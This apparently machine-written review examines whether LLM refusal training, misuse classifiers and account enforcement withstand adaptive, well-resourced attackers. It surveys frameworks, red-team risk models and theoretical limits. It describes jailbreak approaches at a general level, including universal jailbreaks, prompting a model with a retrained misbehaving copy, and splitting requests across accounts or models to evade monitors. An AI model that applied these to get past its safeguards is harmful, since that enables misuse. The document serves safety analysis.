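# Does safety training hold against adaptive attackers with more resources than its designers assumed?

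## How models are taught to refuse, and what an adaptive attacker is

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The training text covers virology, chemistry and flaws in widely used software, so a model that can help a student or a security engineer can often help someone who means harm. Developers therefore train the model to refuse some requests, and they add filters, monitoring and rules about who gets access.

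*Safety alignment* is training that makes a model behave as its developer intends, which here mainly means declining to help with serious harm. *Refusal training* is the part that teaches a model to decline. A *safeguard* is any protection against misuse, inside the model or around it, and a *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both accept that some jailbreaks will succeed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a statement about the safeguards on a model released that June, says full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, says OpenAI expects that jailbreaks covering many harmful requests exist for any model of this type. OpenAI aims to make finding one take considerable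 time and effort. The dispute is therefore over how many resources an attack requires and which attackers have them.

### Teaching a model to refuse

After its first round of training, a model only continues text and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers begin by training it on example conversations in which the assistant answers harmless requests well and refuses harmful ones. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more probable.

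Preference training comes next. Each item now holds a request and two answers, one of which people (or another model) prefer. For a harmful request the preferred answer is the refusal. As Halloran (2026), in *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, recounts, the early method trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would like better, then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to push the main model towards high-scoring answers. A later method, direct preference optimisation, does without the reward model. For a request *x* with preferred answer *w* and rejected answer *l*, it adjusts the weights to make this quantity small, on average over the training pairs:

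−log σ( β · [ r(x, w) − r(x, l) ] ), where r(x, y) = log( P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x) )

P(y | x) is the probability that a model gives answer *y* to request *x*. "Old" is the model before this stage, and "new" is the one being trained. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and the constant β controls how much the new model can differ from the old. If β is 1, and training has doubled the probability of the refusal and halved that of the harmful answer, the difference in brackets is log 4, σ of that is 0.8, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.22.

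The average covers only the training pairs. For every other request, the developer relies on the model to generalise from what it has learned, and sometimes it generalises the wrong thing. Earlier work had found that Meta's Llama-3 models refused to set up remote access to a computer when the request contained words like "hack" or "backdoor", but complied when those words were removed. Halloran then took five *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and retrain, that could operate software tools for a user, and trained them on pairs that included such innocent-sounding requests. Refusals rose by an average factor of 1.4 with direct preference optimisation and 1.6 with a safety-specific variant, but no model refused more than 47% of the harmful requests. The attacks were a fixed set of plainly worded instructions, so this is a poor result against very little effort. However, it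 covers only five open-weight models and one kind of request, and the leading commercial systems get far more safety training.

OpenAI attributed such failures to models having to infer the rules from examples and then answer instantly. Older methods use the written policy only to label the examples, so the model never sees it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train the model on the policy itself without human-written answers. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers, to be helpful, using no safety data. It then adds the relevant policy text to each safety-related request and has the model reason to an answer. It filters out bad results using a reward model that has access to the policy. OpenAI then removes the policy text and trains the model on the requests, the reasoning that refers to the policy, and the answers.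 This teaches the model to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, reinforcement learning with the same reward model improves the reasoning.

OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks than its predecessor GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training extended well to unfamiliar situations. In a published example, o1 decoded a request hidden in a simple cipher, recognised the trick and refused. These results are evidence that reasoning helps, but the jailbreaks in the comparison came from a published benchmark, and known tricks are easier to resist than an attacker who is working on o1 in particular. The method also depends on a capable model to supply the reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) covers the variant in which a stronger model writes the training answers for a weaker one, and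 reports that larger teachers produced fewer harmful answers to learn from.

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained models to give *safe completions*. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* uses the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, and who may be planning a display or a bomb. The older method trained models to infer the user's intent and then comply or refuse. The newer method grades the safety of the answer, so the model can explain the general point and leave out dangerous detail. Testers therefore have to judge whether an answer would have helped an attacker, not just count refusals. OpenAI also uses adversarial training, in which attacker models generate jailbreaks and the target model is trained to withstand them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra also learned a second, stricter refusal boundary, which OpenAI can switch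 on for users it considers high-risk.

### The layers around the model

Both companies stack several imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them, an approach called *defence in depth*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals by the model, safety classifiers around it, and detection and disruption after the fact.

A *misuse classifier* is a separate, usually smaller AI system that blocks harmful requests or answers. Astra has several, and in higher-risk uses some of them read the model's internal activity while it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text until a further check clears or blocks it. A fast classifier also screens every conversation for anything related to biological, chemical or cyber risks. It sends those passages to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threat types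 and blocks high-risk answers.

OpenAI supplements its classifiers with account enforcement. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically, and in some cases manually, with sanctions ranging from stricter blocking to a ban. OpenAI also offers vetted access, through which security researchers and life-science organisations that pass verification can get help that the public system withholds, under continued monitoring.

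Banning an attacker makes all their later requests harder, because they need another account, whereas a refusal affects only one request.

Anthropic builds in what it calls a safety margin by setting its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary they enforce still gets harmless answers. The margin also causes needless refusals for legitimate users. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

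How much protection the layers give together depends on whether they miss the same attacks. If each of two layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. An attacker who studies the system will look for a way to disguise requests that gets past every layer. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared misses less likely.

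### Attackers, access and budgets

A *threat model* describes who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and what resources they have. An attacker with *black-box access* sees only the system's responses, while one with *white-box access* also sees the weights and internal states. Anyone has white-box access to an open-weight model. For Astra, OpenAI gave outside testers intermediate, "grey-box" access, which showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Such authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses are called *red-teaming*.

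The *attacker budget* is the money, queries, computing power, expert hours and accounts an attacker can use. Researchers use *attack success rate* to mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests that succeed at least once. If a tester tries each of 100 harmful requests 50 times, and each request gets through exactly once, the rate is 2% by the first measure and 100% by the second.

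A *static attack* is fixed in advance. An *adaptive attacker* studies a particular defence and keeps changing the attack until it works or the budget runs out. OpenAI tested Astra both ways, with the outer safeguards off. The static test used prompts from attacker models, half of them from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and 98.2% of the most severe biological ones, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59.0% and 10.3%. The gap is partly due to the prompts, which, as OpenAI notes, were designed to jailbreak earlier models rather than Astra.

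OpenAI's other test used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is the right rule for serious harm, because one success in 100 attempts is enough for an attacker. Astra again did better than earlier models, and these attackers differed considerably from those used in its training.

Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A *narrow jailbreak* unblocks one specific behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* unblocks a whole class of harmful requests with a single technique, which the attacker can reuse. Anthropic adds a milder category, the minor jailbreak, which gets no further than the safety margin. Its proposed severity scale, drafted with other companies, scores a jailbreak on its breadth, how hard the technique is to obtain, how much human effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how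 far it takes the user beyond existing tools. The last criterion is close to *uplift*, the amount by which a model improves an attacker's chance of causing harm over the tools already available. A universal jailbreak may provide no uplift if the model is weak.

### Designing for an enemy who knows the system

Security engineers argued about what to assume of attackers long before language models existed. In 1883, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second required that the system need no secrecy and that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must rest on the choice of key alone and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Every secret is a place where the system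 can break, so designers should keep few secrets and make them easy to replace.

A model trained to refuse has no key in this sense. Its protection is its trained behaviour, and when somebody finds a way round that, the developer cannot simply issue a new key. Developers still keep some secrets. OpenAI, for example, withholds parts of its safeguards report because they might help attackers. But much of its internal red-teaming comes closer to Kerckhoffs's standard, because the testers could read Astra's chain of thought and the safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see.

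Image recognition researchers learned this lesson most painfully. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the pixels raise the classifier's error fastest. Researchers proposed many defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews early work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten methods they tested for detecting such images.

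*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the best-known count of defences broken by adaptive attacks. It examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that all claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, which stops attackers who follow it blindly but doesn't remove the images that fool the model. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

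One of these defences resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues optimised an attack over the random choices by sampling them, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence recoded the brightness of each pixel and trained the classifier on attacks against the recoded images. Its designers measured 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack brought this down to 30%, because the classifier had learned to resist a weak one. Plain adversarial training without the recoding did better, at 47%.

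After this, researchers began testing their defences against adaptive attacks. The share doing so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and circumvented all of them. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas and reported on every one they picked, so selective reporting does not explain the result. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. But they fitted each attack to its defence, whereas many designers had reused attacks that had beaten some earlier defence. Designers seem to be poor judges of how hard they have tried to break their own work. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which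 is less convincing now that OpenAI uses AI attackers for some of its red-teaming.

Adversarial training did provide modest robustness. Both of the defences that Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below their claimed robustness used it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and does not carry over from one threat model to another. Defences with mathematical guarantees also exist, but they typically cover only changes too small for the eye to detect.

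This record may not carry over directly to language models, because the attackers' circumstances differ. The image attackers had the model's weights, unlimited attempts and no account that could be banned, while someone attacking a commercial assistant usually has none of these advantages. However, a person writing to a chatbot can write anything, whereas the image attackers had to keep the picture looking the same. The record is a strong reason to distrust a defence that only its designers have attacked, but estimating the failure rate of deployed assistants requires tests of language-model defences.

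### What a robustness claim covers

A complete claim that a system is robust has the form "every attacker in class A with a budget of at most B has at most a probability *e* of success." Authors often leave out one or more of the attacker class, the budget and the probability.

Suppose a toy model refuses every harmful request unless the request contains a secret word, which the designer picked at random from a public, alphabetical list of 1,000 words. Let A be static black-box attackers, who fix their guesses in advance, let B be ten requests, and let *e* be 1%. The claim is true, since ten guesses among 1,000 words succeed with probability 10/1,000, or 1%.

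The same kind of attacker is certain to succeed with 1,000 requests, and an attacker who can read the secret word in the model's code needs only one. If each refusal reveals whether the guess came before or after the secret word in the alphabet, a static attacker ignores that information, but an adaptive attacker guesses the middle word, discards half the list, and repeats. Ten requests are enough to search 1,023 words this way, so the chance of success rises from 1% to 100% with the same access and the same budget. The original claim is still true in each case, but it doesn't cover any of these attackers.

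Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against attackers with full white-box access who change no pixel by more than 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Here *e* is 10%. They deliberately leave out B because they consider it meaningless to cap an attacker's computing artificially, since a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. Yet OpenAI relies on a budget when it aims to make universal jailbreaks expensive. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because a budget limit is useful when real attackers run into it. Ten seconds of computing deters nobody, but months of expert work would deter many people, as would having to find a fresh account every few attempts.

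That leaves two questions about any model that refuses, and they need different evidence. The first is whether refusal learned on training examples extends to inputs designed to defeat it. The recoded-brightness defence failed because its training did not extend to a stronger attack. Experiments on models can address this question by fixing A and B and measuring *e*.

The second question is whether the assumed limits on attackers are true. The random-resizing defence failed on this point because its designers underestimated how much computation an attacker could do. Checking these limits requires facts about attackers that more thorough testing of the model can't provide, such as what they know, what they can buy, how many accounts they can open and how long they will keep trying. These facts can change even if the model doesn't. Computing gets cheaper and attack methods become public, so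 a limit that held at release may be false a year later.

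## What existing protections assume about attackers

For more than a decade, a sophisticated break-in took scarce expertise and a lot of manual work. The people who stole data from the credit agency Equifax, for example, spent months on it. Attackers therefore picked a few valuable targets or ran generic automated tools against thousands, and defenders came to assume that nobody could afford a tailored attack on every small business. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) make this assumption false. They add that the protections on AI models also depend on assumptions about what attackers can do and afford, which become less reliable as agents become more capable and widely available.

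### Cheap attacks on many targets

Zhuo and colleagues consider an attacker who wants money, has technical skill and can use the best AI agents, but is short of human labour. They exclude state capabilities, new ways of breaking encryption and inside access. The attacker cares only about total profit, not about which victims pay.

An attack is worth attempting when its chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost. Suppose a tailored attack on a small firm works one time in 20 and yields $1,000 when it does, an average of $50 per attempt. Nobody would bother if each attempt took $5,000 of expert labour. But if an agent can make the attempt for $5, the attacker earns an average of $45 per firm, or $450,000 from 10,000 firms, even though 95% of the attacks fail.

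Agents therefore don't have to be expert hackers to be useful to criminals. In February 2026 they mostly weren't experts. Zhuo and colleagues list 12.5% as the best result on CVE-bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real software flaws. Agents have improved a great deal since then. In September OpenAI released Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

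Zhuo and colleagues review the protections that developers use and find them all inadequate. Developers filter malware and exploit code out of the training data, but many attacks come from reasoning about how a system works, and an agent with internet access can look up what its training left out. People keep finding new jailbreaks to get around refusal training, which is also challenged by plans in which each step looks harmless. Output filters check individual requests and answers, so they can miss the same plans. Anyone who has the weights can cheaply retrain the model to remove refusals and run it without a filter. Access rules stop helping once comparable models are available to download, because a developer can't update a copy on someone else's computer.

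The paper contains no experiments of its own, and it treats two claims as one even though they need different evidence. The claim that attackers will use an open-weight model instead is strong, but it has no bearing on whether a closed model's refusals hold. If the best closed model is much more capable than the best downloadable one, its refusals still keep attackers from using the extra capability. The claim that refusals also fail on closed models needs an estimate of the resources needed to get past them, which Zhuo and colleagues don't give.

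That cost matters less to their attacker than to someone with a single target. A $14,000 jailbreak adds only $1.40 per firm if it keeps working for all 10,000 attacks in the example above. If the developer notices and patches it after 100 attacks, the jailbreak adds $140 per firm and the attacker loses money. Monitoring and patching can therefore make these attacks unprofitable even when a skilled person can get past the model's refusals. Zhuo and colleagues seem to underrate this because they examine each safeguard on its own.

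They consider the objection that criminals will be slow to adopt agents, which are unreliable and may lack the stealth an attack needs. They answer that phishing kits were also unreliable at first, and criminals used them anyway because they were cheap. This seems right for attackers who can fail and try again, but less so for those who have only one chance at a well-guarded target.

### Whether defenders get the same tools

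One reply is that defenders can use the same agents, and Zhuo and colleagues partly agree. They want defenders to train hacking agents inside isolated test networks and use the findings to build agents that only defend. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage.

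Defenders have some lasting advantages. A software company can read its own code, search it for flaws before release, and protect every customer with one fix. But somebody has to write the fix and customers have to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that remains open. Zhuo and colleagues expect the new attacks to fall mainly on niche web services and barely maintained embedded systems, where there may be nobody to run a defensive agent. These advantages therefore help large software companies much more than the targets that most worry Zhuo and colleagues.

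The defenders' advantage also depends on refusals. If vetted defenders get full help from the best model and attackers don't, defenders stay ahead as long as the safeguards hold and open-weight models lag behind. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber capabilities would also prevent some legitimate defensive work. Most defenders will stop when refused, but a determined attacker will look for a jailbreak. If attackers can bypass refusals with little effort, defenders could therefore be worse off than with no refusals.

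All of this concerns crime for profit. Somebody who wants to build a biological weapon can't make 10,000 cheap attempts, because each one takes materials and laboratory work. The companies' policies cover that kind of attacker in more detail.

### Which attackers the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what protections those capabilities require. It is good evidence of which attackers the developer intends to stop, but it can't show whether real attackers stay within the limits it describes, because a company can write "novice" in a policy without finding out what novices know or can buy.

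Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's own standards, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements, including those in California and the EU.

| Company and threshold | Attackers in scope | Stated resources |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | No figure |
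| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | Teams with support from recent PhDs from top international programmes | Millions of dollars |
| Anthropic: automated research in key fields | Any users, including those with the backing of leading states, and malicious staff up to the chief executive | Insiders have the fullest possible access |
| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | No figure |
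| OpenAI: novel biological threats | Experts | No figure |
| OpenAI: large-scale cyber operations | Small organisations | No figure |

Anthropic's policy covers the widest range of attackers, but the company doesn't commit to stopping all of them. For each threshold, the policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following unilaterally. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends safeguards that make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to jailbreak models reliably. Its own plan at that threshold is to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to share specific threats with policymakers. The policy describes an attacker with millions of dollars, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its safeguards will stop one. Even for attackers with basic training, Anthropic expects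 to meet the recommended standard but doesn't guarantee it, because of "continually adaptive attackers".

The policy has a fourth threshold, for misaligned AI systems, but none for cyberattacks. Fable 5's safeguards do cover cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the aim for the model is to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, but it gives no figure for "very expensive".

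Thieves and insiders don't need a jailbreak if they can copy the weights. At its lowest threshold, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft, which leaves out a patient, well-funded thief. In May 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company narrowed ASL-3, its security standard at the time, to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded explicitly only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections, and its table of thresholds includes malicious employees only at the threshold for automated research.

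In its framework, OpenAI sets its lower biological threshold with terrorism by non-state actors in mind, and compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Its examples of malicious users include professional hackers as well as terrorists, and its security rules cover outside and inside adversaries, but it doesn't specify how much money or time any of them would have. Its list of possible tests includes red-teaming that measures "success per resources" and a count of how many accounts testers can open without detection. However, OpenAI doesn't specify how much success at a given budget would be too much.

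The 2025 framework also had no safeguard standard for Critical models, and it committed OpenAI to halting further development until there was one. OpenAI has since released Astra at the Critical level, so the 2025 text can't fully describe what Astra's safeguards must withstand. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming.

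OpenAI's governance framework serves as its public summary under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The attackers OpenAI names in it are novices, small organisations and experts. OpenAI also sets the threshold for harm there at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, far below the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in its Preparedness Framework. More attackers matter at the lower threshold because far more groups could do $1 billion of damage. OpenAI also undertakes to record foreseeable changes that might undermine its reasons for accepting a risk, and a sharp fall in the price of jailbreaks would be one.

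Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. In an inability case, the developer shows that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In a control case, the model can do it, and the developer shows that protections prevent misuse. Assumptions about attackers' budgets matter mainly in control cases, since jailbreaking can't extract a capability the model lacks. They matter a little in inability cases too, because attackers may get more out of a model than its evaluators did. For this reason, OpenAI treats the results of its capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

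The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published principles for evaluating safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows the five steps in those principles. The developer first describes in detail the attacker and the harm it wants to prevent. It then describes its safeguards, tests them in two steps, and assembles the results into an argument. Starting with the attacker is sensible, but every later step depends on a description that, in this example, the developer writes itself.

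### Turning red-team hours into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues imagine a company whose model could help people cause large-scale harm, and work out how the company could argue that its safeguards keep the risk below a threshold. They assume the attacker is a novice, or "lone wolf", with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

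Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the company grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). The result is a curve for each red-teamer showing how many requests they got answered against the hours they spent.

Banning the testers would slow them down and make the results erratic, so the company tells them when it would have banned them instead of banning them. It adds the time that a separate team needed to get past the identity checks. Finally, it combines the curves and extends them into an estimate of E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

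The next step converts this delay into a chance of success. If a novice makes Q requests a day, then *r* requests take r/Q days on a model without safeguards. On the protected model they take E(r) longer, and Clymer and colleagues assume that the novice ends up with the same chance of success:

p_protected( r/Q + E(r) ) = p_unprotected( r/Q )

Suppose a novice who makes 10 requests a day would have a 5% chance of success after 20 days without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards for those 200 requests takes another 40 days, the novice needs 60 days to reach the same 5% chance. In this calculation, the safeguards reduce risk only when people who would otherwise have succeeded give up first.

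The yearly risk is then

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after time *t*, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The company calculates R for a world with the protected model and for a world without any model, and the difference is the uplift.

Red-teaming supplies only E(r). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and the chance of success without AI. They also estimate Q and the chance of success with an unprotected model, with some help from capability tests. The risk is proportional to the number of attempts, *a*, so a tenfold error in *a* makes the risk estimate wrong by a factor of ten, however good the red-teaming was. Even E(r) includes some judgement, because testers can't open accounts illegally and experts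 have to allow for attackers who do.

Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions, "some of which are false", though they think developers can make all of them conservative. The assumption least suited to adaptive attackers is that novices will ask a protected model the same questions, in the same order, as they would ask an unprotected one. A novice who adapts would drop the questions that trigger the safeguards and find those answers elsewhere. The measured evasion time would then overstate the effort the attack requires.

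Clymer and colleagues also consider what happens if somebody releases a universal jailbreak after launch. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a company that always responded within one month would have had time to improve its safeguards or restrict access. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts, and news of an easy method could well lead to more attempts. They accept that the approach probably fails for harms that take only a few days or a few requests, which likely include some cyberattacks.

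### When a jailbreak gets cheaper

The most important guess in this method is how much time attackers would spend. An invented example, using money instead of time, shows why. Suppose 1,000 people a year want to misuse a model, and 50 of them would spend $14,000 on a jailbreak while 600 would spend $300.

| Price of a jailbreak | Share willing to pay | Number who get through |
|---|---|---|
| $14,000 | 5% | 50 |
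| $300 | 60% | 600 |

When the price of a successful attack falls from $14,000 to $300, the number of attackers who get through rises from 50 to 600. The attackers haven't become richer or more determined, and the model may not have changed, since somebody may have found a cheaper method. At a price in between, such as $3,000, the number could be anywhere between those two figures.

Getting help from the model is only part of causing harm. If one in 100 attackers who get that help succeeds, the fall in price raises the number of successful attacks from one every two years to six a year. The real increase would probably be smaller, because people willing to pay $14,000 are likely to be more determined and capable than people willing to pay only $300.

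Outside testers can measure the price of a jailbreak, but the 5% and the 60% are much harder to find out, because would-be attackers don't answer surveys and the ones who give up leave little evidence. If the true share at $14,000 were 10%, twice as many people would get through as the developer expected, and no test of the model would reveal the error.

The example also assumes that each attacker must obtain a jailbreak separately. If one of the 50 publishes a universal jailbreak, the other 950 can use it with almost no effort or expense until the developer patches it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company guards against this by buying jailbreaks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and by updating its safeguards every 24 hours. These measures only work against jailbreaks that somebody offers for sale or that the company detects.

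### Seven limits that protections rely on

Money is the easiest limit to state, but most of the frameworks don't include it. The $30,000 limit for a lone novice excludes people who pool their money or have a rich backer. It also assumes a fixed budget, but a criminal group can use the profits from its first attacks to fund more, and the same budget pays for more attempts as AI gets cheaper.

Clymer and colleagues measure the difficulty of an attack mostly by how much of a person's time it takes, which is reasonable if a person has to search for the jailbreak. An attacker who can set an agent to search overnight spends money on computing but needs very little of their own time. Elapsed time still limits such an attacker if the developer patches quickly, because the agent then has to start again.

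The frameworks define an attacker's skill as expertise relevant to the harm, which is different from skill at jailbreaking a model. A novice in OpenAI's sense knows some relevant biology or chemistry, but somebody with no laboratory training may be very good at jailbreaking, or may use a method that an expert has posted online. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more competent than the average novice, which accounts for novices working alone but not for those who borrow methods from the world's best jailbreakers.

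Banning an account hinders an attacker only if they can't easily get another one. OpenAI lists identity checks that stop banned users from returning in large numbers, and tests of whether those checks work. The checks are less effective if attackers can buy accounts that other people have already verified. An attacker with several accounts can also spread requests across them so that none looks especially suspicious.

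Attackers tend to learn more about a defence after release. Users share what they find, and each refusal or ban reveals a little about what triggers it. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their red team at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have, and let it search the internet for new jailbreaks while the model is in use. Tests run before launch can't include what attackers learn later, which is a good reason to keep testing.

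Most of these protections also assume that the attacker can reach the model only through the developer's API. The example safety case includes the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That may be true of a closed model with good security, but not if a capable thief copies the weights. For an open-weight model, it is false from the day of release. OpenAI's framework allows for this by calling for capability tests that include retraining the model if the company plans to release the weights.

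The last assumed limit is that the attacker uses only one model. Both companies consider what other developers' models can do, but mainly to judge how much risk their own adds. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards remain stronger than the other company's. But an attacker can combine models, using a strong model for the requests it accepts and taking the rest to a weaker model that doesn't refuse them. Each developer then sees only part of the attack. Either model could appear to give little dangerous help when tested alone, even if the two together give a lot.

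## What has been proved about limited and unlimited attackers

Three theoretical papers give reasons to doubt that refusals and filters can hold against an attacker with no limits. If they could, developers wouldn't need to guess how much money or patience attackers have. One paper covers training, one covers filters that judge what a text means, and one covers filters with much less computing power than the model. An attack that nobody can find does no harm, so it matters whether each proof only shows that a successful attack exists or also gives a way to find one.

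### A long enough prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a trained model as a mixture of a badly behaved model and a well-behaved one. The probability of any text *s* is then

P(s) = α · P_bad(s) + (1 − α) · P_good(s)

where α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad component's average score is at most some negative number γ, whatever prompt it receives.

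They also assume that the two components stay distinguishable. When the bad component writes a text, each new sentence must be more probable under it than under the good component, and the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second must average more than some constant β.

The main step of the proof is Bayes' rule. Once the model has read a prompt *s*, the odds that it continues as the bad component are

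α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

A prompt of *n* sentences in the style of the bad component makes the second fraction roughly e^(βn). If β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150. A model that starts at one in a thousand reaches odds of about 1 to 7 after one sentence, 22 to 1 after two and more than 3,000 to 1 after three. However small α is, the odds eventually pass any number you like. To bring the model's average score within ε of γ, a prompt of this length is enough:

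n = (1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences

| α | log 1/α | Sentences needed if β = 5 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 4.0 |
| One in a billion | 20.7 | 5.3 |

Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the first term and makes the whole prompt about 50% longer. Other defences don't do much better. Generating 1,000 answers to every request and returning only the best-behaved one lengthens the required prompt by only log(1,000)/β sentences, which is 1.4 in this example. Fixed instructions placed before the user's prompt do somewhat more, since the prompt length an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

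In the proof, the prompt can be found by sampling it from the bad component. No attacker can extract that component from a model, but Wolf and colleagues found that a substitute works. They retrained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model, to behave badly, and used its output to prompt the original. The original began behaving badly within a few sentences, roughly as the formula predicts. The attack therefore needed a model that the attacker could retrain, some computing power, and a very short prompt.

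However, the behaviours in these experiments concerned agreeableness and attitudes to immigration. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, and an unpleasant sentence is much easier to produce than a long, accurate answer about a weapon. The condition on β matters more than the one on α, because language models give practically every text some probability above zero. Whether the bad component stays distinguishable for serious misuse has to be tested, and if the difference fades as the prompt grows, the required length may grow faster than the logarithm. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be about five times smaller for a model without safety training. They conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, which would partly undo the benefit.

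More recently, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) extended the argument to training combined with filters in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They argue that training which only reweights a model's answers cannot make any harmful answer impossible. In their experiments, harmful output fell as they gave the filters more queries, then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that some harmful output would remain however many queries the filters had, because they identified harm by keywords, and some of the remaining output may have been harmless text that contained those keywords.

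### Judging a text by its meaning

A filter outside the model can block an answer no matter how probable the model makes it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define such a filter as a rule that passes any text in a permitted set and replaces any other, for instance with a refusal. They then ask whether any rule can sort texts correctly by meaning.

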